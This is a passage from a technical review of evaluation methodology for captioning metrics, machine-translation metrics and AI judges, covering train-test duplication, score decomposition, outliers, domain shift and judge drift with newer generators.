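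The usual safeguard, which stops training when the score on a separate validation set stops improving, does not control this inflation. Pearl's validation score varied by at most 0.5 points between passes, so the stopping point was close to arbitrary, and so was the amount of inflation in any single run's reported score.

Zhang and colleagues do not call this proof, because the duplicates were not assigned at random. But a shortage of useful data is unlikely to explain why one model falls further behind the other with every pass on exactly the samples that the other had trained on. Memorization explains why the gap appears on those samples, how large it is and why it grows.

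### Why Pearl gained more than DENEB

The amount of overlap between training and test data does not determine how much a score is inflated. DENEB's training set contains half of the Polaris test samples, yet its gain specific to duplicates was only 0.33 points, with an interval that includes zero. Its lead on duplicated samples grew from 0.1 points after the first pass to at most 0.9 later.

One difference is how often a caption is repeated in training. Spica stores a caption once per rating, so Pearl trained on each duplicated caption an average of 6.4 times per pass. Nebula stores each caption once with its mean rating, so DENEB trained on it once per pass. The other is how much a model can memorize. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues trained simpler models on the same kinds of features. They split the training images into five parts and trained five copies of each model, leaving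 out a different part each time. For any sample, four copies had trained on its image and one had not, and the difference between their scores shows how much training on the sample helped.

| Training set and test set | Copies of each duplicated caption in training | Gain, ridge regression | Gain, three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula, tested on Polaris | 1.0 | +2.0 | +3.2 |
| Spica, tested on Polaris | 6.4 | +2.1 | +8.4 |
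| Polaris, tested on Spica | 6.4 | +3.2 | +10.7 |
| Polaris, tested on Nebula | 6.4 | +5.6 | +21.4 |

A ridge regression is a weighted sum of the features, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, so it has little room to store individual answers. The network gained more than the ridge regression in every row. Its gain rose from 3.2 points on Nebula, which has single copies, to 8.4 points on Spica, which has 6.4 copies, while the ridge regression's gain barely changed. Repetition therefore seems to have mattered only for the network, which has more room to store answers. But Spica is also much larger than Nebula, so size may explain part of the difference.

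Rigel is harder to assess because its developers released only one trained version and no training code. Zhang and colleagues instead compared it with a prompted judge that had no training on human ratings. Rigel led this judge by 2.2 points on duplicated Polaris samples and by 1.7 on unseen images, and the difference between the two leads is not significant. However, the same indirect method recovers only about half of Pearl's known inflation, so it could miss a few points of inflation in Rigel's score.

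### What this does to published results

Zhang and colleagues do not dispute the result each paper reports for its own metric. In all four papers, the new metric's training set contains at most 0.1% of any test set in the paper. Hirano and colleagues, for example, tested Pearl on Nebula and older benchmarks. The inflated 61.32 on Polaris comes from the audit's own retraining.

The risk arises in comparisons across collections. The papers on DENEB, Pearl and Rigel use Polos as a baseline on the Nebula test set, although Polos's training data contain 24.4% of that set. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Polos with and without the duplicates, the version with them scored 1.69 points higher on Nebula. They found no significant inflation for the version of Polos that its developers released. Any inflation would favor Polos, so DENEB, Pearl and Rigel may be further ahead of it than their papers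 report.

EXPERT was trained on both Polaris and Nebula and evaluated on both test sets. Its training files contain 50.2% of the Polaris test samples and 24.4% of the Nebula ones. Nobody has retrained it without those samples. Because Pearl and DENEB responded so differently, we can't infer from the overlap alone whether EXPERT's scores are too high.

### Detecting bad captions and ranking the rest

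Even without duplicates, a high tau on these test sets is weak evidence that a metric can tell a good caption from a slightly better one. About a quarter of the samples in each recent test set have the lowest human score, and most of those captions don't belong to the image. Kendall's tau combines a metric's ability to detect these mismatched captions with its ability to rank the rest.

The captioning papers mostly use a version called tau-c, which allows for ties:

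τ_c = 2(C − D) / ( n²(m − 1)/m )

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, n is the number of samples, and m is the number of distinct human scores. Suppose n_L samples have the lowest human score and n_A have a higher one. Two samples with the lowest human score tie, so they add nothing to C or D. The evaluator correctly orders a pair with one sample from each group with a probability equal to its AUC, which measures how well its scores separate unacceptable outputs from acceptable ones. The n_L·n_A such pairs together add n_L·n_A(2·AUC − 1) to C − D.

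The remaining pairs lie entirely within the upper group. If the metric has a tau-c of τ_A on that group, and the group has m_A distinct scores, then rearranging the definition shows that they add τ_A·n_A²(m_A − 1)/(2m_A). Putting both amounts into the formula gives

τ_c = w_det(2·AUC − 1) + w_rank·τ_A

w_det = 2m/(m − 1) · n_L·n_A/n²

w_rank = m(m_A − 1)/((m − 1)m_A) · n_A²/n²

The weights depend only on the test set. If it has five score levels and a quarter of its samples are at the lowest, w_det is 2.5 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.469 and w_rank is 0.9375 × 0.75² = 0.527. For an evaluator with an AUC of 0.96 and a ranking tau of 0.30, detection contributes 0.469 × (2 × 0.96 − 1) = 0.431 and ranking contributes 0.527 × 0.30 = 0.158. Detection therefore supplies 73% of the total of 0.589.

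A metric with the same AUC would still have an overall tau of 0.431 if it ordered the acceptable captions at random. Raising the ranking tau from 0.30 to 0.40, a large improvement in the harder ability, would raise the overall tau by only 0.053.

The real test sets look much like this example. Detection accounts for 70% of the best metric's tau on Polaris, 68% on Nebula and 73% on Spica. On Flickr8k-CF, an older benchmark where 88% of the samples have the lowest score, it accounts for 97%. On Polaris, nearly all the metrics that do more than count shared words are about equally good at detection, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but their ranking taus range from 0.20 to 0.33.

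Detection on these sets is also very easy. Zhang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf text model to compare each caption with the most similar human-written caption for the same image, without using the image itself. On Polaris and Spica, this separated captions whose only rating was the lowest from all others with an AUC of 0.98.

Measuring the two abilities separately can change which metric appears better. CLIPScore measures how close a caption and an image are in the vector space of a pretrained model, and BLEU-1 counts the words that a caption shares with human-written ones. CLIPScore beats BLEU-1 on all three recent test sets as a whole, but loses to it on all three once the lowest-score captions are removed. A developer choosing between two competent captioning systems needs the ranking ability, and on these sets BLEU-1, though cruder, ranks the remaining captions better.

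### Ranking the metrics again

Zhang and colleagues then ranked 33 metrics under a protocol with five rules:

1. Rank a learned metric only with a version whose training data contain none of the test samples, retraining it if necessary.
2. Report tau over all samples and over those above the lowest score. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the metric picks the caption that people prefer for the same image.
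3. Compare metrics on the same resampled sets of images, correct for the number of comparisons, and name the metrics that the test cannot separate from the leader.
4. Train each learned metric at least three times, and state how the final version was chosen.
5. Show how well human raters agree on the same samples, as a point of orientation and not an upper limit.

The ranking included three open vision-language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, prompted to act as judges. They rated each caption from 0 to 9, with or without human-written reference captions. When given references, they took the top three places on Polaris and Spica, both over all samples and over only those above the lowest score. The fine-tuned judge Rigel came first on the three older benchmarks, but it has no rank on the recent sets because there is no version trained without the duplicates.

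Some of the scores over all samples show how much the order depends on the benchmark:

| Metric | Polaris test | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted judge on Polaris | 60.5 (1st) | 55.4 (17th) |
| Ridge regression | 59.5 (4th) | 58.1 (5th) |
| Polos | 58.9 (7th) | 54.7 (20th) |
| DENEB | 58.3 (10th) | 56.3 (12th) |
| Pearl | 57.6 (12th) | 58.5 (3rd) |
| Rigel | not ranked | 59.9 (1st) |

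With the duplicates left in its training data, Pearl's 61.32 would have put it first on Polaris.

Part of the prompted judges' fall on Flickr8k-Expert occurs because 58% of its samples have the lowest score, and the judges are worse at detecting those samples than at ranking the rest. Above the lowest score, several of the judges are in the leading group. The reversal between Polos and Pearl may have a different cause. Polos was trained on Polaris, so the Polaris test set matches its training data, while Flickr8k-Expert is new to both evaluators.

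The ridge regression helps show how much the more elaborate metrics add. It came fourth on all three recent sets, slightly ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl, although several of the differences were not statistically significant. Over all six benchmarks, it was significantly better in 8 of 18 comparisons with those three metrics and significantly worse in one. However, its features came from a newer pretrained network. When it used the same network as Polos, it scored about the same as Polos on the recent sets, which suggests that much of a learned metric's score on those sets comes from the pretrained network and not from the design built on top.

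The recent test sets are also poor at separating good metrics, despite their size. Only one of the nine pairwise comparisons among Polos, DENEB and Pearl is significant on these sets, whereas eight of nine are significant on the older benchmarks. Much of the recent sets' data consists of captions with the lowest score and repeated ratings of the same caption. Polaris has only 539 pairs of captions that describe the same image and have different human scores, compared with 14,605 in Flickr8k-Expert.

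The judges' first place also calls for some caution, because their developers do not document the pretraining data image by image. The judges may have trained on some of the test images and reference captions, though probably not on the human scores. Hirano and colleagues said they built Pearl partly because language models tend to favor text they generated themselves, and these benchmarks cannot test whether that tendency helped the judges. Scores also depend on small details of use. Changing how the program read one judge's rating moved its score on Flickr8k-Expert by 2.4 to 3.0 points, more than the gap between many neighboring metrics.

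### Outlying systems in translation

Translation researchers ran into a similar problem years earlier, when comparing whole systems. From 2014, WMT judged metrics mainly by Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that one or two very bad systems could produce most of that correlation.

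English-to-German translation in 2019, with 22 systems, is a clear example. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores. Without the two weakest systems, which were outliers, its correlation was −0.01. BLEU fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and the better metrics fell less, so differences between the metrics were easier to see once the outliers were removed. Outliers can also make a metric look worse. In English-to-Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and the metric's correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it.

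Suppose a metric's scores for nine systems have no relation to the human scores. Add a tenth system that lies ten standard deviations below the others' average on both scales. Pearson's correlation rises from 0 to 0.91. Kendall's tau rises only to 0.20, because it uses only the order of each pair of systems, and the new system appears in 9 of the 45 pairs.

Mathur and colleagues recommended removing outliers before computing Pearson's correlation. Their rule drops any system whose human score is more than 2.5 times the typical distance from the median. The rule uses only human scores, because a system that the metric scores very inaccurately is evidence about the metric and should stay in.

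WMT switched to pairwise accuracy in 2021, partly because of these outliers, according to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). But *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) reports that Pearson's correlation made up half of the combined score in 2023, and objects that some of those correlations were computed from as few as 12 systems.

In 2024 WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues had proposed. Ordinary pairwise accuracy asks only whether the metric and the human raters prefer the same system. The soft version also compares how confident they are:

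SPA = average over pairs of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Here p is the p-value for the hypothesis that one system is better than the other. It is near 0 when the evidence clearly favors the first system, near 1 when it clearly favors the second, and 0.5 when it favors neither. Because p stays between 0 and 1, a terrible system has limited influence. The soft version of pairwise accuracy also distinguishes metrics more finely. For English-to-German in 2022, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, with 108 significant differences between metrics, while the soft version gave them 21 values, with 163 significant differences.

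Pairwise measures limit the effect of a single outlier, but a large group of easy items can still dominate the result. This happened in the captioning benchmarks, which already used Kendall's tau. A quarter of the samples were at the bottom of the scale, so the result mostly reflected how well the evaluator detected them.

Easy comparisons can also come from the source material. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* cites findings that a model that reads only the source sentence can achieve a meaningful correlation with human scores, presumably because some sentences are harder to translate than others. According to Deutsch and colleagues, WMT traditionally compared translations of the same source sentence, but in 2021 it pooled all translations together. A source-only model has to give every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't rank them, but under pooling it still gets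 credit for predicting which sentences are hard.

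## Changing the subject matter: translation metrics in medicine and chemistry

A test set without duplicates or too many easy items still covers only one kind of text. Translation metrics are useful for studying what happens on other kinds because their training data is unusually well known. Fine-tuned metrics such as COMET get most of their training ratings from WMT, and developers test them on newer WMT data, which often covers the same subjects, such as news. If these metrics agree less with people on medical text, the text may simply be harder to judge, in which case metrics not fitted to human ratings, such as BLEU, should also agree less. If they don't, the fine-tuned metrics' training is the more likely cause.

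### Biomedical abstracts

In 2022 the organizers of WMT's metrics competition described fine-tuned metrics as "robust to different domains". *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of that claim. The study used abstracts of biomedical papers in 11 language pairs, translated by 21 systems for an earlier WMT competition. Forty-six linguists with experience of biomedical texts marked the errors in each sentence and graded their severity, producing about 25,000 judgments. This procedure, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), converts the marks into a score, weighting major errors more heavily than minor ones.

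Zouhar and colleagues then computed Kendall's tau between these judgments and 15 metrics, and did the same on WMT data. Averaging their figures by kind of metric gives:

| Kind of metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead over word matching, WMT | Lead over word matching, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 | | |
| Pretrained only (Prism, BERTScore) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
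| Fine-tuned (COMET, UniTE, BLEURT) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Prompted judge (GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |

The pretrained metrics use a language model but no human ratings. Prism scores a translation by the probability that a multilingual model assigns to it, and BERTScore by how close its word vectors are to those of a reference. Tau also depends on how good the translations in a test set are, so the last two columns matter most to the argument. Zouhar and colleagues assumed that word matching works equally well on any subject and measured every other metric against it. On biomedical text, the fine-tuned metrics lost about two thirds of their lead over word matching, while the pretrained ones gained.

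A version of COMET still had the highest tau on the biomedical data, at 0.284, so the result is no reason to go back to BLEU. But the ranking below it changed a great deal. The version of Prism that needs no reference translation came last of the 15 metrics on WMT but third on biomedical text.

Further experiments on three of the language pairs pointed to the human ratings as the cause. COMET and BERTScore both build on the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa. When Zouhar and colleagues trained that model further on biomedical text, BERTScore improved and COMET didn't. They also retrained COMET with different amounts of WMT ratings. One pass through the first set of ratings gave a tau of 0.324 on WMT and 0.282 on biomedical text. Further passes changed both only slightly, so COMET had not learned to judge biomedical text and then forgotten how. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's tau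 on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

### Objections to the comparison

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed part of the biomedical data. The annotators had marked no error in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% in WMT, so many pairs of translations tie. The reanalysis therefore replaced plain tau with Deutsch and colleagues' tie-aware pairwise accuracy, and compared only translations of the same sentence. For Chinese to English, no metric consistently beat a trivial rule that calls every pair a tie, so we can learn little about the metrics from low scores on that part of the data.

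They also disputed the assumption about word matching. On English-to-Russian biomedical text, BLEU beat the trivial rule by nearly 20 percentage points, but on WMT news it was barely ahead. Biomedical writing is literal and formulaic, which probably makes it easier to judge a translation by its wording. If the baseline improves, a metric that performs as before will seem worse by comparison.

This objection weakens the original finding but doesn't remove it. The fine-tuned metrics' lead over word matching shrank by 0.093 between the two datasets. Less than a third of that came from a 0.027 rise in the average tau for word matching, and the rest came from a fall in the fine-tuned metrics' own tau. The contrast with Prism and BERTScore doesn't depend on BLEU, because their tau rose on the same segments and labels on which COMET's fell.

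The two datasets also differ in more than subject, and no reanalysis can fix that. Different systems produced the biomedical translations, and different people marked them. Too few segments had a second annotator to measure how well annotators agreed. A metric's tau could have fallen because the biomedical annotators were less consistent, or because the translations were closer in quality.

### The same systems and annotators in three domains

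Schmidt and colleagues therefore collected new data in which only the text changed. They took English sentences from WMT news, European Medicines Agency documents, and the logs of shift workers at pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The logs are terse notes full of abbreviations and technical terms, and because they belong to a company, no public model should have trained on them. The same six systems translated all three kinds of text into German, Korean and Chinese. For each language, the same pool of annotators judged every domain, and at least two people judged each segment. They marked errors as minor or major and then gave the translation an overall score, a method called error span annotation. The dataset contains 18,800 of these annotations.

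None of the metrics used reference translations. xCOMET, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi were fine-tuned on human ratings, while Remedy was trained on pairs of translations, as a reward model is. GEMBA prompted GPT-4o to judge the translations.

The metrics looked robust on single segments. For English to Chinese, the average accuracy of the fine-tuned metrics was 0.60 on news and 0.62 on the plant logs, and Remedy's rose from 0.62 to 0.69. In every domain and language, at least one metric came within about 0.05 of the rate at which people agreed with each other. The metrics looked less robust when Schmidt and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to compare whole translation systems by their average scores. On news, the metrics agreed with people at 0.85 to 0.91, close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. On the plant logs, the metrics typically agreed with people at only 0.78 to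 0.87, while people agreed with each other at 0.96 or higher.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a test covers five pairs of translation systems, and in each pair one system produces the better translation of every segment. Each annotator picks the better translation 70% of the time, and the errors are random. Two annotators then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of segments.

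A steady metric scores the better translation higher 66% of the time for every pair of systems. A biased metric does so 75% of the time on four of the pairs but only 30% of the time on the fifth, where it tends to give the worse system higher scores, so it also averages 66%. If the metrics' mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, each metric agrees with a single annotator 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 56% of the time.

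| Agreement between | Single segments | Averages over many segments |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 58% | 100% |
| Steady metric and annotator | 56% | 100% |
| Biased metric and annotator | 56% | 80% |

On single segments, the two metrics look equally good and almost as reliable as a person. Averaging over many segments cancels the annotators' random errors, so they come to agree on every pair of systems. It also cancels the steady metric's errors. But the biased metric still gets the fifth pair wrong, and does so more consistently as more segments are added.

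For English to German, Schmidt and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they averaged scores over groups of segments. On the plant logs, the gap between human agreement and the best metric was about 0.04 for single segments. As the groups grew, human agreement approached 1.0, while the metrics levelled off at around 0.8. On news, the metrics' agreement with people kept rising along with human agreement.

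Another way to reduce noise is to average several people's scores for the same segment. Only the German news and medical data had enough annotators for this. Comparing the average scores of two pairs of annotators, instead of the scores of two individuals, raised human agreement by 0.11 on news and 0.10 on medical text. Scoring the metrics against the average of four annotators raised their accuracy by 0.06 on news but only 0.03 on medical text. Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no meaningful gain, which suggests that they make many of the same mistakes. Using several metrics instead of one therefore does little to protect against errors caused by a change of subject.

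The system-level gap is based on few comparisons. Six systems make at most 15 pairs, and misranking one clear-cut pair lowers the score by about 0.07, so the difference between 0.96 and the metrics' scores equals between one and three misranked pairs per language. The gap appeared in all three languages, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the six systems were the same each time.

### What went wrong in the fine-tuned metrics

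One reversal resembles the fifth pair in the example. On German translations of medical documents, people rated the commercial system DeepL well above the open model X-ALMA. The fine-tuned metrics rated X-ALMA well above DeepL, although they had ranked the two correctly on news. X-ALMA's developers may have tuned it on data or metrics related to these evaluators, but Schmidt and colleagues did not test this, and they found no such reversal in Korean or Chinese.

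The fine-tuned metrics also scored translations of the plant logs lower than people did, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. A constant error like this wouldn't affect a choice between two systems on the same text, but it would mislead a company that compares quality across departments or sends every translation below a fixed score to a human editor.

xCOMET marks the errors it detects, which helps explain the low scores. On the plant logs it marked 80% of the characters that people had marked as errors, but people had marked only 23% of the characters that it flagged. When one person's marks were compared with another's, both figures were 53%. A baseline that sees the translation but not the English original was pessimistic in much the same way. The fine-tuned metrics were probably reacting to the clipped, unfamiliar style of the logs, which the translations share, more than to mistranslation.

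GEMBA held up better. Its average scores mostly stayed within 0.15 standard deviations of the human ones in every domain. On medical text, its agreement with people about which systems were better was 0.85 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for the fine-tuned metrics and Remedy. But on the German plant logs, it ranked X-ALMA above Microsoft's translator, which people had ranked clearly higher.

This seems to contradict Zouhar and colleagues, whose prompted judge lost its whole lead over word matching on biomedical text. Their version of GEMBA ran on an older model, and they tested only single segments, where prompted judges are weakest. The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) report that large language models did well at comparing systems but worse than reference-based baseline metrics on segments. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, GEMBA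 was no better on single segments than the baseline that does not use the original, but it was about 0.08 ahead on groups of at least six segments.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Schmidt and colleagues recommend always reporting a metric's agreement with people next to inter-annotator agreement on the same items. A drop in the metric's agreement means little if agreement between annotators dropped just as far, and a steady figure can hide a problem if the annotators agreed more with each other.

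When labels are noisy, though, a metric can match the agreement between annotators and still make many errors. In the example above, two annotators agree on 58% of segments, but a perfect metric would agree with a single annotator on 70%. On German news, Remedy agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, at 0.58 against 0.55.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, show that agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other can be a low standard. They compared four prompted judges with human annotators on WMT data and on web pages in 70 language pairs. On WMT data from 2023, with MQM, they measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Every combination of people and judges fell well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.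 On Chinese-to-English scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were too low to rely on.

Human annotators had particular trouble agreeing on whether a translation contained any errors. Two rounds of annotation matched on error-free segments with an F1 of only 0.10, probably because most segments were long and a reader can nearly always find something to improve. On major errors, the judges' agreement with people (F1 of 0.31 to 0.43) came fairly close to the agreement between human rounds (0.45). On minor errors, the judges' agreement with people was 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between human rounds. As translation systems improve, minor errors make up more of the difference between them, so a judge that agrees with people on today's systems may not agree with them on better ones.

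When human agreement is this low, the comparison is informative only once the noise is reduced. Extra annotators are expensive, so Schmidt and colleagues suggest averaging over small groups of segments. They found that six or fewer segments are often enough to distinguish a good metric from a random one.

### Informal text and film catchphrases

Casual writing, like technical writing, is far from WMT news. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared xCOMET with an AI judge on translations written for a particular audience. The two disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social media posts, but in only about 10% on formal text such as how-to guides. The disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, and the rather formal reference translations may have lowered xCOMET's scores for casual wording.

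*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, November 2026) compared metrics with a human reader on text where a good translation often has to depart from the original. It used 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote as memes, chosen through an online audience poll. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the films' subtitles into English under six conditions. In one, they had no help. In others, they received a list of the memes, the list with human-approved notes on why each line is difficult, or the list and notes with approved translations.

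The notes changed the translations considerably. In one film, a kindergarten director playing the wolf introduces himself with a mock-menacing rhyme. Without the note, the models almost always turned it into accurate prose, which lost the joke. With the note, Opus 5.5 produced a rhyme.

One person, Zamaraeva, judged all the English translations, without knowing which condition had produced each one. The study then ranked the six conditions by the human scores and by each evaluator's scores for the same lines. The average Spearman correlations over the five films were:

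| Evaluator | GPT-6 Sol's translations | Opus 5.5's translations |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| MetricX-24 | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| xCOMET | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the notes and approved translations | +0.80 | +0.73 |

The three fine-tuned metrics tended to reverse the human ranking, placing unaided translation among the best conditions and translation with the notes among the worst. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute this to a preference for translations that stay close to the source. In news, closer translations are usually better, so closeness can serve as a proxy for quality, but it fails on a line whose point is a rhyme or an allusion. Part of the shift may also be a change of criterion, because the human judge considered whether the joke survived, which few WMT annotators have to do.

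The reversal is clearest for CometKiwi, while xCOMET's scores for Opus 5.5's translations have almost no relation to the human ranking. Each ranking covers only six conditions, with one translation per condition, and the only judge of the English had also approved the notes and the model translations. Martínez separately judged Galician translations of one film by an older model, and the metrics did not reproduce the human order there either. Sonnet 5.5's high correlations depended on the human-approved material. When it read the whole subtitle file without the notes or approved translations, its correlations with the human ranking were −0.21 and −0.32.

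## Changing the systems being scored: judges and newer models

A learned evaluator can face unfamiliar data even when the subject matter stays the same, because the systems it scores keep improving. Developers can train it only on outputs that already exist, but then use it on newer systems. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) called this "quality drift" and warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019. A safety team screening a newly released model has the same problem.

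Better systems make fewer errors, and the errors that remain are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 language models checked answers from 15 generators. Most of the checkers recognized correct answers reliably, but they missed a larger share of the wrong answers when the generator was strong. Weak generators make surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which a judge can spot without solving the problem. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

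A judge's overall agreement can rise even when it misses a larger share of errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 25% of the time, the judge's verdict is correct on 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 70 = 75% of answers. Now suppose a newer generator is right 75% of the time, and the judge still accepts 90% of its correct answers but rejects only 50% of its wrong ones. The verdict is correct on 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80% of answers, five points more than before, although the judge now misses 50% of errors instead of 30%. A fair comparison needs the same balance of right and wrong answers from both generators.

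### Early tests on translations and stories

BLEURT is a regression metric that compares a translation with a human reference. Sellam and colleagues simulated quality drift using translations from WMT's 2017 competition. They trained BLEURT mostly on low-rated translations and tested it mostly on high-rated ones, varying the skew of the training and test sets separately.

As the test translations improved, agreement with people fell for every metric, including BLEU and BERTScore. Those two don't learn from human ratings, so their decline suggests that good translations are harder to rank. Skewing the training data lowered agreement further. A basic version of BLEURT dropped below BERTScore at a moderate skew and below BLEU at a stronger one. Part of that drop may be due to a shortage of data, because the strongest skew left only 11.9% of the 5,344 training ratings.

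As a remedy, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BLEURT on about 6.5 million altered sentences from Wikipedia before training it on human ratings. During pretraining, it learned to predict signals such as BERTScore and whether one sentence implies another. The pretrained version did worse than BLEU and BERTScore only at the most extreme skew.

Guan and Huang (2020) tried to avoid the problem with *UNION*, a metric for short stories that uses no generator's outputs for training. It was trained to tell human-written stories from corrupted copies with repeated text, shuffled sentences, swapped words or an added "not". On five-sentence stories from the ROCStories dataset, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with human ratings. The correlation was only 0.04 for a classifier trained to tell human stories from generated ones, even though its training stories came from the same generators as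 the test stories. UNION's correlation also changed less than those of the other metrics when Guan and Huang varied the share of good and bad stories in the test set.

UNION's agreement with human ratings still depended on which generator wrote the stories. *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collected new ratings of stories from five generators. On ROCStories, UNION's correlation with these ratings was 0.41 over all the stories, but between 0.10 and 0.32 within a single generator. The pooled correlation partly reflects UNION's ability to tell good generators from bad ones. Stories by one generator also probably vary less in quality, which lowers the correlation within each generator. Each generator supplied only 200 stories per dataset, so the standard error of each within-generator correlation is about 0.07, and some of the variation between generators is noise.

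Changing the dataset had a clearer effect. On WritingPrompts, a collection of longer stories, UNION's correlation was 0.33 when trained on that dataset and 0.23 when trained on ROCStories. On ROCStories, it was 0.41 when trained on ROCStories and 0.21 when trained on WritingPrompts. Both versions scored the same stories in each comparison, so a harder test can't explain the gap.

### A controlled test of fine-tuned judges

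Singh and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to AI judges. They used about 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. Their scores fell into two groups, which Singh and colleagues call weak and strong generators. The four weak generators, which were older or smaller models, were right 17% to 26% of the time on DeepScaleR and 34% to 43% on MMLU-Pro. The five strong generators, which were newer or larger, were right 42% to 50% of the time on DeepScaleR and 56% to 69% on MMLU-Pro.

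Each test item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same generator, so the judge can't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. The weak and strong test sets use the same questions. A judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

The judges were trained from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, but the MMLU-Pro experiments used only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o wrote the sample judgments for training. Singh and colleagues compared three training recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the correct samples; direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses the incorrect ones; and a combination of the two.

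No judge was trained on responses from its own base model, because models tend to treat their own errors differently from other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this with six models checking answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself.

Let A(w, s) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones, and so on. Singh and colleagues define

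future-proofing = A(w, s) − A(w, w)

benefit of retraining = A(s, s) − A(w, s)

backward compatibility = A(s, w) − A(w, w)

strong-to-weak shift = A(s, w) − A(s, s)

These four measures use questions that the judge did not see in training. A fifth, question generalization, compares accuracy on such questions with accuracy on training questions, using fresh responses to both. Over all judges and recipes, the results in percentage points are:

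| Measure | DeepScaleR, average (range) | MMLU-Pro, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −3.6 (−6.2 to −0.9) | −0.9 (−1.8 to −0.1) |
| Benefit of retraining | +4.1 (+0.3 to +7.6) | +2.7 (+1.3 to +4.4) |
| Backward compatibility | −1.1 (−3.3 to +2.1) | +0.7 (−0.2 to +1.4) |
| Strong-to-weak shift | −1.6 (−3.4 to +1.9) | −1.0 (−2.0 to −0.4) |
| Question generalization | −4.9 (−10.2 to +0.6) | −2.8 (−4.5 to −1.1) |

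Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, and retraining on strong responses helped in every case. The gain depended heavily on the training method. On DeepScaleR, it averaged 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. The retrained judges could also replace the old ones, since they lost little accuracy on weak responses and sometimes improved.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than long chains of reasoning. A judge may therefore go out of date faster in some subjects than in others.

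### Harder responses or an outdated judge

A fall in accuracy on strong responses does not show that the judge is out of date, because the responses may be harder to judge. Singh and colleagues also tested the three models before any fine-tuning, which helps separate the two explanations. The average accuracies on DeepScaleR are:

| Judge | Weak responses | Strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 35.1% | 31.6% |
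| Trained on weak responses | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong responses | 53.4% | 55.0% |

The models were 3.5 points less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones before fine-tuning, and 3.6 points less accurate after training on weak responses. That training raised accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds, so its benefit carried over to unfamiliar generators. Most of the negative future-proofing score therefore seems to come from strong responses being harder to judge. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy was lower on strong responses by an average of about 1.4 points before fine-tuning and 0.9 after it.

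The benefit of retraining is better evidence that a judge is out of date. Both judges score the same strong responses, so the difficulty of those responses can't account for the 4.1-point difference. If strong responses were better training material in general, the retrained judges should also have done better on weak responses. They did slightly worse on DeepScaleR but slightly better on MMLU-Pro, so better training material may explain part of the smaller benefit on MMLU-Pro.

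The two measures can give different results for the same judge. With SFT, the Llama judge fell by 4.2 points on strong responses but gained only 0.3 from retraining. With DPO, the Ministral judge fell by only 1.6 points but gained 4.3 from retraining. Choosing which of the two to retrain by the size of the fall alone would therefore favor the judge that gained less.

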